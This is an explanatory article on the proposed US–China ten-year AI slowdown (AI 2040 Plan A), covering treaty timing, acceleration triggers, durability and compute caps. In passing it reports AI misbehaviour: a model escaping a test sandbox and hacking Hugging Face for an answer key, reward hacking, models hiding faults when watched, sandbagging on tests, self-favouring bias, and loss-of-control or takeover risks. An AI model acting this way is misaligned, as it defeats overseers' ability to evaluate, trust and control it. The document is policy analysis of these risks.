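# Designing a ten-year, internationally coordinated slowdown of AI at the point where AI research is automated

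## The ten-year slowdown proposal and the ideas it rests on

The ten-year AI slowdown is a proposed international agreement, led by the United States and China, to slow the development of the most capable AI systems for roughly a decade. It would start around the point where AI systems can do most of the work of AI research. Development would continue in steps that the governments agree on, and each side would be able to check what the other is doing. The purpose is to delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive work) until researchers know how to make it safe and more than a handful of people would have a say over it. The fullest version of the idea is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026.

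### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. It is built on a neural network, a piece of software whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training. They start with random weights, run examples of text, code or images through the network, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can continue a text sensibly. Training continues with tasks, such as repairing a program. Developers grade the network's attempts and adjust the weights to make whatever earned a good grade more likely. Inference is the use of the trained model, with its weights fixed, to answer a user's question or work through a task.

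Training an AI system requires data, algorithms and compute, or computing power, most of which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and often count stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The algorithms are the methods used in training, including the layout of the network, the procedure for adjusting its weights and the way its outputs are graded. Algorithmic progress means improving these methods so that the same compute yields more capable AI. The distinction between compute and algorithms matters a good deal in designing an agreement, because inspectors can count chips, but a better algorithm may be an idea that one researcher can keep in their head.

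### AI research automation

People at AI companies think up experiments, code and run them, read the results, and use what they learn in the next big training run. AI research automation is the point at which AI systems do most of that work. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, noted that AI systems were already writing huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither company had fully automated its research.

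The reason to expect a jump is a feedback loop. A company with an AI that does research well can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, day and night, each working faster than a person. Suppose this makes research ten times as fast. Five years of progress at the old pace then takes six months. The models at the end of those six months are better researchers than the earlier ones, so the next five years' worth of progress takes even less time. When this process is very fast, it is usually called an intelligence explosion.

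How far the loop would go is uncertain. Experiments need chips as well as researchers, and automation multiplies only the researchers, so a shortage of compute could keep the speed-up well below what one would expect from their number. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that nobody knows how much faster research would get. He guesses that going from full automation to superintelligence would take between a few months and a year. One supplement to *AI 2040*, quoted in the unofficial *Executive summary* of the scenario, gives an even shorter final period. Without a deal, superintelligence arrives only two months after top-expert-level AI, meaning AI that at least matches the best human experts across fields. Both figures are forecasts of something nobody has yet observed.

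Some readers reject the premise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario implausible and sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people, like Lee, who do not. Mowshowitz thinks Lee is wrong, but concludes that someone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, which seems right. The agreement has real drawbacks, and such a person would expect very little benefit from it.

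### The two dangers

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Training does not guarantee it, because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns good grades, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. Kokotajlo gave a mundane example in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Some of the coding tasks that companies train on are impossible to solve in the intended way, so only attempts that cheat earn a reward, and the weights shift towards cheating. Companies look for such tasks and remove them, but a company in a race does not make removing every one its highest priority.

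The same interview covered an incident from that summer, when OpenAI gave one of its most advanced models a very hard hacking test inside a closed environment. The model exploited previously unknown software flaws to get out, reached the internet, and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answer key. It was apparently only trying to get a high score, so the incident is poor evidence of a long-term plot, but it is decent evidence that a capable model may go much further than its developers expect in pursuit of a narrow goal. Kokotajlo expects the goals to grow more ambitious as companies give models longer tasks, such as running a division of a corporation for profit.

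A failure that testing does not catch would be worse. A misaligned model that can tell when people are watching might behave well until it no longer needs to. Speed makes this harder to manage. If the newest design is a week old and another AI system invented it, the people nominally in charge depend on AI summaries to know what is going on. Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control in an AI race.

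The other danger is that whoever controls a company's superintelligence could use it to seize power, and this could happen even if alignment turns out to be easy and the superintelligence follows orders. *AI 2040* describes a tiny group, possibly one person, in effective control of the world's only superintelligences for some months, with options that amount to taking over the world. Milder versions could come sooner. Kokotajlo cited an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude was more likely to recommend a job when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. The effect was not large, but a similar tilt towards a political candidate, across millions of conversations, might swing an election and would be hard to prove. Much later, if AI systems command robot armies, the police and the armed services would no longer be an obstacle to a coup.

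There is some tension between preventing loss of control and preventing concentration of power. A single careful, secretive project far ahead of everyone else might seem a good way to prevent loss of control, since no competitor would be pressing it to hurry, but it would be about the worst possible arrangement for concentration of power. The proposal therefore combines delay with openness and several competing developers.

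Kokotajlo also lists war between great powers, mass unemployment, and misuse by terrorists or criminals, but ranks all three lower. People outside his group worry about his top two problems, loss of control and concentration of power, too. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, lists both among the ways things could go badly wrong. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a "Take-Off" scenario in which misaligned systems pose severe risks while racing makes safety a lower priority.

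### Why rivals find it hard to slow down alone

A developer that slows down alone can delay dangerous AI only for as long as its lead lasts. Kokotajlo estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by about six months. They could pause for two months and stay ahead, but if they paused for a year, they would lose the lead halfway through, and a developer that had not paused would build the dangerous system anyway. A Chinese developer is in a worse position, since it would be pausing while already behind. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too.

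*AI 2040* does not expect the leading company to slow down unilaterally. Events since then have complicated that view a little. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking for governments to have the ability to slow AI development and to coordinate on it internationally. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging. In September, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The companies are therefore not refusing outright, but a voluntary promise binds only those who make it, and the US and Chinese governments are further from committing to a slowdown. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged that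 the two countries were not ready to slow down, though they had plenty to talk about.

### From Greenblatt's ranking to AI 2040

The time available for safety work therefore depends on who is willing to cooperate. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranked the options by the political will they require. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and yields about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, the leading company acts alone and spends its own lead of two to nine months on alignment before handing the work over to AI systems, perhaps in a rather improvised way. In Plan D, the company gives little institutional support, and a small internal team does what it can with limited compute. In Plan E, almost nobody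 is trying to reduce misalignment risk.

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and the gap between them is more informative than either number. Greenblatt recommended putting most effort into Plans C and D, rather than Plan A, based on how likely each situation was as well as how risky.

Nine months later Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040* with Thomas Larsen (who led the project), Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland and Kokotajlo. The scenario reuses the letters for the choices open to an American president in 2029, but all except Plan A have slightly different meanings.

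| Plan | Greenblatt | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation, about ten years | Verified US–China deal, superintelligence in 2040 |
| B | US government secures one to three years of lead | US slows down a little and also acts against China's AI programme, possibly by sabotage |
| C | Leading company spends its lead of two to nine months | US gives up a few months of its lead for safeguards |
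| D | Small team inside a company with little support | Companies race as fast as they can |
| E | Almost no dedicated effort | (none) |
| S | (none) | "Shut it all down" |

Plan S most closely resembles the halt treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted. *AI 2040* expresses some sympathy for Plan S but expects it to be less stable than Plan A.

### A recommendation in the form of a story

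Several of the people who wrote *AI 2040* had earlier written *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast whose stated goal was predictive accuracy. *AI 2040* is also a year-by-year narrative with numbers attached, but its writers call it primarily a recommendation. They assume that the US government adopts their policy, and then try to predict what would follow. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when that benefits them.

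The authors wrote the plan as a story because of a method they call scenario scrutiny, which tests a policy by writing out, step by step, a plausible world in which it succeeds. This exposes gaps and side effects in many policies that sound reasonable. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique the plan while the team was writing it, complained (as Mowshowitz reports) that readers struggle to tell which events are goals and which are included for realism. His complaint seems fair, and it applies to most of the dates in the scenario. The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it.

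### Plan A's principles and timeline

Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles.

- Governments buy time by prohibiting intelligence explosions, so that AI improves at something closer to its historical pace.
- Developers publish their research and training methods, or "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it to Axios, in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).
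- AI spreads widely, with companies in several countries catching up to the frontier.
- The deal stays reversible: if it collapses, the parties destroy the computing power they have added since it began.

AI would spread mainly because of slower progress and open research, since followers can catch up with a leader that neither rushes nor keeps secrets. Reversibility matters because the countries would go on building data centres during the slowdown, and a deal that broke down after years of building could leave the world worse off than no deal. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it about ten times as fast. If the last stretch to superintelligence would take a year on the chips available in 2029, it would take a little over a month on a hundred times as many.

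In the scenario, 2027 and 2028 look much like the present, with richer companies and more capable AI agents, and AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 presidential election. The United States and China strike their deal in 2029. Without it, superintelligence would have appeared in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*. From the early 2030s, the two countries raise a shared capability ceiling, the highest level of AI ability allowed at a given time, until AI reaches top-expert level in the middle of the decade. They then pause and set very large numbers of these systems to work on alignment under close guard. Superintelligence comes in 2040, though the plan allows a longer pause if alignment is still unsolved. The length of about ten years is a compromise between how long the research may take and how long such an agreement might last.

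A deal in 2029 could be too late if AI advances as fast as Kokotajlo expects. His median estimate for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. The scenario puts superintelligence without a deal in 2030, which matches Larsen's median estimate. Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that one possible regret about the story is that almost nothing important happens in it before the international deal. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, and that it would make an agreement with China more likely.

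"Slowdown" is also a slightly misleading word for the scenario. The ceiling limits how capable each AI system may be, but the number of copies at work keeps growing, under looser limits. By 2032–33 the economy is growing at around 85% a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

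## When the slowdown starts and how long it lasts

The slowdown in *AI 2040* runs from 2029 to 2040, but its start and its length are separate choices. The right start depends on how useful and how dangerous AI systems have become, and the right length depends on how long two rivals can keep an agreement working. The two choices interact mainly because agreements tend not to last, so one that begins while AI is still fairly harmless may collapse just when it is needed.

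### Slowing now, at automation, or afterwards

The clearest proposal for stopping now is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, with no fixed end date. If the halt starts early, nobody has to identify the last safe moment, and there is no dangerous model to steal or leak. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November forecast from the AI Futures Project, expect that if a company trains a fully automated AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe even the weights. A stolen copy could keep running in secret even if governments later signed an agreement.

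The main drawback of stopping now is that safety researchers would have weaker AI systems to help them. Kokotajlo said in the July interview with 80,000 Hours that a decade of purely human research would probably not be enough to solve alignment (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Verification is not ready either. Alexander estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare, and until then governments would have to rely heavily on trust. Political will is also lacking, although it has grown since September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

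Waiting until AI research is becoming automated helps with all of these. By then AI systems can do much of the safety work, engineers may have finished the monitoring equipment, and officials have probably seen enough alarming incidents to take the problem seriously. But if Kokotajlo is right that full automation leads to superintelligence within a few months to a year, there is hardly time to negotiate anything. The first START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks. Its replacement, New START, took about a year even with experienced negotiators.

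Waiting until after AI research is automated would provide the best evidence and the most capable AI research assistants, but an intelligence explosion might already be under way, and the leading company would have the most to lose by stopping. The assistants might also be untrustworthy. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to align a fully automated researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put everyone in an extremely bad position. Few people recommend waiting this long, but governments will end up doing so if they insist on proof before acting.

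One way to avoid the problem is to sign a treaty early whose limits take effect later. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposes a treaty that would restrict development only when models came too close to posing a global threat. A network of AI safety institutes that includes China would judge whether a model was safe. This seems to be the best available option, since the parties could build the verification system before the limits took effect. But someone would have to decide that the condition had been met, at a time when several powerful companies and at least one government would prefer to delay that decision.

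### Measuring the speed of research

The most direct trigger is a multiplier, which measures how many times faster AI progresses because AI systems do research. Anthropic already uses one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The threshold is met when AI progresses at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic already has.

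The best measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models (Cotra works there, but not on this assessment). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and they are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

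The public evidence does not quite support that conclusion. It is mainly scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025 these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its growth, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. That is understandable for a company, but a rival government could hardly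 accept a treaty trigger based on evidence it cannot see.

A treaty would also have to specify what is getting faster. Cotra explains why doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing at the same rate, the algorithmic part has to triple for the total to double, from half of the original total to one and a half times it. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of research labour, so tripling output on the same chips takes nine times as much labour.

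Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic employees informally report about twelve. On the same assumptions, doubling research labour would raise overall progress by only about 20%. A threshold of "two" could therefore describe Anthropic today or a much earlier point, depending on which quantity the negotiators meant.

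The most obvious way to game the multiplier is to leave the best models out of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. A company can also choose a faster "normal" rate as its baseline, which makes the present rate look less unusual.

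A company that measures its own acceleration may not need to cheat to delay the slowdown, because when the result is close to the threshold, it can honestly report that it hasn't reached it yet. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

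### Counting tasks and testing models

Another possible trigger is the share of research tasks that AI does. Anthropic has published a graph that groups its research tasks by how far AI has automated them. The share is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how someone divides the work into tasks. A company could raise the share by splitting the automated work into many small tasks and grouping the work that people still do into a few large ones, or lower it by doing the reverse.

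Even an honestly reported share of research work done by AI is hard to convert into research speed. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go ten times as fast. At 99%, it would go a hundred times as fast. The last few percentage points therefore affect speed far more than the first fifty, and in that range, how one hard-to-automate task is classified could change the answer.

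Companies could instead count the code that AI writes, but Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that a jump in code output can overstate the speed-up of research. When code becomes easier to produce, people use it to test more ideas, but they may not find good ideas any more often. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling, so the size of this effect is unsettled.

In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds them up. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. A treaty trigger that waits until AI does all the research could miss a period in which people are still nominally doing research but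 the pace of progress has doubled or tripled.

Inspectors can run capability tests without relying on a company's account of its own work. METR's best-known test measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human-expert hours, that it completes about half the time. But the test loses precision just when a trigger would depend on it. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The test had few tasks left that were difficult enough for the model, and METR had only guessed how long a person would need for many of the longest tasks.

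It is also unclear what score should count. The AI Futures Project defines an "automated coder" as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that they do not know what time horizon corresponds to this, or whether any finite one does. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the necessary horizon, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one after being impressed by a single model (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). It is reasonable to revise a forecast this way, but such estimates are a weak basis for international law. Developers could also submit a weaker model for testing, and a model that recognises a test might underperform on purpose.

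None of these measures seems safe to use alone. A sensible agreement would probably take effect when any one of several thresholds was crossed, set those thresholds well short of full automation, and have outside inspectors take the measurements on unreleased models. This would produce some false alarms, each of which would mean a few months of slower progress, but missing a real crossing could make the whole agreement pointless.

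### What the latest forecasts mean for a 2029 start

Forecasts for the automation of AI research have moved much earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 at the beginning of the year to mid-2028 by April. In July, his median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. The METR assessment then led to another revision. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, announced that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance of top-expert-level AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

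They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's graph of automated tasks gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Their full model of AI progress, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI in November 2026, gives a median date of February 2027. They derive the 1.7 figure from METR's assessment.

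The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use data from one company and the METR assessment influenced the forecasters more than anything else. The forecasters also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. If the true acceleration is nearer 1.3, much of the case for 2027 disappears. Still, less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as 1.7 by November. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. If well-informed forecasters can miss by this much in a few months, governments should not plan on seeing the critical moment far in advance.

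If the new forecasts are right, a 2029 agreement comes too late. Even a crash programme to build monitoring equipment, started now, would take one to two years and finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project chose 2029 because its scenario needed a date, and it describes that scenario as succeeding "only in the nick of time". Lifland and colleagues now recommend an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowing, followed by the international agreement. That means starting with weaker verification than the plan calls for and improving it later.

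### How long agreements last

Alexander wants to finish within a decade or two, mainly because the deal may collapse. As precedents, he cites START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the 2015 agreement that restricted Iran's nuclear programme. The dates of these agreements only partly support his argument.

| Agreement | Took effect | Ended | Working life |
|---|---|---|---|
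| START | December 1994 | December 2009 | 15 years, its full term |
| New START | February 2011 | February 2026 | 15 years on paper, 12 until Russia suspended its participation |
| Iran nuclear deal | January 2016 | United States withdrew in May 2018 | A little over two years |

Ten years is shorter than either nuclear treaty lasted and several times as long as the Iran deal did. Alexander counts START and New START together, which gives about 28 years before the suspension, with a 14-month gap between them. The treaty limiting missile defences lasted about as long, from 1972 to 2002, as did the one banning intermediate-range missiles, from 1988 to 2019. This record fits Alexander's looser "decade or two" reasonably well, but it doesn't support ten years in particular, and it shows that some agreements fail almost at once.

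The legal form may explain some of the difference. The US Senate approved both START treaties, whereas President Obama made the Iran deal without a Senate vote, and his successor withdrew from it. An agreement running from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, so ratification would be worth a lot of effort.

New START also shows how a treaty can weaken while still in force. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, so the treaty lacked one of its main checks for the last six of its fifteen years. Both countries could tolerate this because nuclear arsenals change slowly. An AI agreement probably could not withstand a similar gap, since a country that escaped inspection for even a year might advance its AI a great deal.

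The other cheating-related limit on the slowdown's length is the time a hidden project would need to reach an intelligence explosion. Alexander reports an estimate of somewhat more than a decade for a project using 1.5% of a country's chips. That time counts from the start of the agreement, even if relations between the governments are excellent.

### The falling cost of a dangerous training run

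Better chips and algorithms also limit how long the slowdown can last. Verification works because dangerous training currently takes enormous data centres. If the same training could be done on hardware that a university owns, inspectors would be unlikely to find it.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. That makes a given result about 2.8 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a dangerous training run that costs $10 billion today would cost $10 million in about 80 months, or just over six and a half years, because a 1,000-fold drop takes about ten halvings.

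If the agreement halves the rate, so that the cost takes sixteen months to fall by half instead of eight, the answer becomes 13.3 years. After a decade, the run would cost about $55 million, compared with about $300,000 at the original rate.

| Cost halves every | Years to $10 million | Years if the agreement halves the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 11.6 | 23.3 |
| 8 months | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 5 months | 4.2 | 8.3 |
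| 3 months | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The table includes the last row because the 2024 estimate used models built before AI did much research. Cotra's reasoning implies that algorithmic progress at Anthropic may now be two to three times as fast as it was, which would cut the halving time to roughly three or four months. Cheaper chips would shorten the time in every row. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, the central estimate falls from 6.6 years to 5.3.

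A budget of $10 million is alarmingly small. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, it would pay for about 2,000 chips for a little over three months, and these would be much easier to hide than a data centre the size of a small city. An agreement that does nothing about algorithms would therefore have trouble lasting ten years at the central rate, regardless of relations between the US and China. An agreement that halves the rate lasts somewhat longer than ten years.

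Progress may not follow a smooth curve, however. In the forum discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers will probably discover and publish a far more efficient learning algorithm, which could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The limit would then arrive suddenly. Another participant thought this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Improvements that work only in very large training runs do little for someone with 2,000 chips, so the cost of small-scale training may fall more slowly than the table suggests. How long the deal can last depends heavily on which of them is right, and the historical averages do not settle the question.

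### Other risks during the delay

The remaining argument against a long delay is that advanced AI might protect people from other disasters. Alexander mentions nuclear war, engineered pandemics, collapsing birth rates, worsening politics and mirror life (artificial organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). Each extra year of alignment research reduces the danger from AI by less than the year before, while these other risks keep accumulating.

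Suppose, for illustration, that the other dangers together carry a 0.3% chance of catastrophe each year, and that a safe superintelligence would remove them. Another year of delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.3 percentage points. Anyone who shares Kokotajlo's view of the odds in an AI race should expect each of the early years to lower it by far more than that, though the thirtieth year might not. Alexander thinks this consideration alone would allow a slightly longer delay than the others do, but still decades rather than centuries.

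The argument is weaker against Plan A than against a halt, because the slowdown would still allow some advanced AI. From the mid-2030s, AI systems at the level of top experts could presumably help with vaccines and disease surveillance. They might also help someone design a pathogen, so the other risks might not stay constant during the slowdown.

### Fifteen to thirty years, or more than ten

Some people who like much of Plan A would still prefer a longer delay. In the same forum discussion, a staff member at Lightcone, an organisation that worked on *AI 2040*, proposed a variant that heavily restricts the supply of compute instead of allowing many new data centres. Algorithms would still improve, but more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. The proposer thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

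This would deal with two of the limits together. With fewer chips, algorithms would improve more slowly, so dangerous training would stay expensive for longer. There would also be less accumulated compute to speed up a race if the deal breaks down. But this wouldn't make governments more patient, and a 30-year agreement would have to last as long as the longest-lived of the arms-control treaties above. It would also give up much of the economic growth that Plan A offers the parties as a reason to stay.

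One participant suggested using the additional decades to raise human intelligence, so that better thinkers could work on alignment. An author of *AI 2040* replied that a large increase across the whole population is very unlikely even in 60 years, and that enhanced people might simply build superintelligence sooner. He accepted, though, that more time could bring better public understanding, or a norm that developers must prove their systems safe. *AI 2040* treats a full halt as a serious proposal that might be better than its own, and so proposes ten years without much confidence.

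Kokotajlo is unsure that a decade is enough for alignment, but he gave 80,000 Hours several reasons why a few months would be too short. Researchers cannot just test, fix and repeat if a model hides its faults. The path to superintelligence may involve several new designs, and some will probably fail badly enough that developers have to stop a training run and start again. Safety measures may also take time, for instance by making training longer. Each of these delays may be fairly short, but they add up.

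He finds ten years plausible because of the AI labour available in the second half. He imagines a billion human-level AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, and thinks they could plausibly solve the problem in a few years, although experiments on large models would not speed up as much. This works only if those systems are already aligned well enough to do the research honestly. If they are not, the slowdown yields something closer to ten years of human research, and governments would have to keep the agreement in force for longer than they had planned.

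## Limits on computing power and on algorithm research

A slowdown can restrict the compute that developers use, the algorithms they invent, or both. Compute is much easier to restrict, partly because inspectors can count chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that large clusters are fairly easy to detect and that governments can stop people from getting the hardware.

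If an agreement limits only computing power or only algorithm research, the other will probably keep advancing. If governments limit only compute, better algorithms will get more out of each chip. If they limit only algorithm research, companies will build more data centres, and any breakthrough that does occur can run on all of them. Plan A limits both but is much stricter about algorithms, while some of its critics would be stricter about compute.

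### A cap on the size of a training run

The most familiar limit is a cap on the FLOP used in a single training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about a month if each performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The European Union's AI Act already has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, though crossing it brings extra duties rather than a ban. The halt treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also relies on training thresholds. A cap stops the next generation of giant models, and inspectors can apply it without judging whether a particular model is dangerous.

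A fixed cap on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. At Epoch AI's central estimate of the rate of improvement, a training run at the cap after three years would match one that used about 23 times as much computing power at the start. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to keep capabilities from rising.

The cap also misses compute that developers use outside the training run. A finished model often does better when it can use more compute on a problem, and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that rapid growth in this use of compute, called inference, could undermine rules based on training thresholds. Developers can also use inference to train new models. They let a model use a great deal of compute on hard problems, train a new model to produce the same answers directly, and repeat the process with the new model. GovAI describes this as a possible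 form of recursive self-improvement. To detect it, inspectors would have to count the compute used to generate the training data as well as the compute used to train on it.

These gaps matter more than they did a few years ago. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites an Epoch AI estimate that compute for the first and largest stage of training grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024, but adds that this growth has since slowed. A cap on compute for that stage could restrict the part of development that companies now depend on least.

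### A cap on research compute

Governments could instead limit the total compute that a company uses for research in a year. This limit would cover experiments and medium-sized training runs, so a company could not avoid it by splitting a large run into smaller ones.

Limiting computing power would also slow the discovery of algorithms, because some discoveries require many expensive experiments. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. For about two years, until 2022, developers followed a mistaken rule, known as Kaplan scaling, for making the best use of a training budget. The correction probably took that long partly because finding the error required a series of massive training runs, although the error also mattered less while models were small. A company with a tight research budget might have taken even longer.

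A cap on research compute does little to slow work on ideas that someone can test on a few chips. It also needs a clear definition of research. Once AI systems do most of the work, a large part of a company's research compute goes to running those systems, which is technically inference. A company that could classify that inference as ordinary product use would keep the AI systems that do most of its research outside the cap. Plan A therefore requires AI systems that work on AI research to run inside the research data centres, where their compute counts toward the cap.

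### A fixed split between customers and research

Kokotajlo suggested to 80,000 Hours that the United States could adopt a simpler rule by itself as an early step: companies would use at most 20% of their compute for research and the rest to serve customers. This fits his view, also expressed there, that AI companies should automate their own jobs only after other people's.

Under the rule, a company that has one million H100-equivalents and uses half of them for research would have to cut its research compute by 60%, from 500,000 H100-equivalents to 200,000. The 300,000 removed from research would move to serving customers. This company's size is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

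How much this slows progress depends on how much research relies on compute. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much compute makes research three times as fast. If that also holds for smaller changes, research speed varies roughly with the square root of compute, and the company would work at about 65% of its old pace. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* reports a steeper estimate from the AI Futures Project, in which ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A larger effect makes sense in that case, because the chips run the AI researchers as well as the experiments.

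| Effect of having a tenth of the compute | Research speed after the 60% cut | Time to make a year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12 months |
| Three times slower (Kokotajlo's guess) | 65% | 19 months |
| Five times slower (the estimate in Forethought) | 53% | 23 months |
| Ten times slower | 40% | 30 months |

The table assumes that the company keeps the same researchers and uses its remaining chips about as well as before. Its least safe assumption is that the company doesn't relabel research as customer service. For example, the company might sell a subsidiary cheap access for running experiments.

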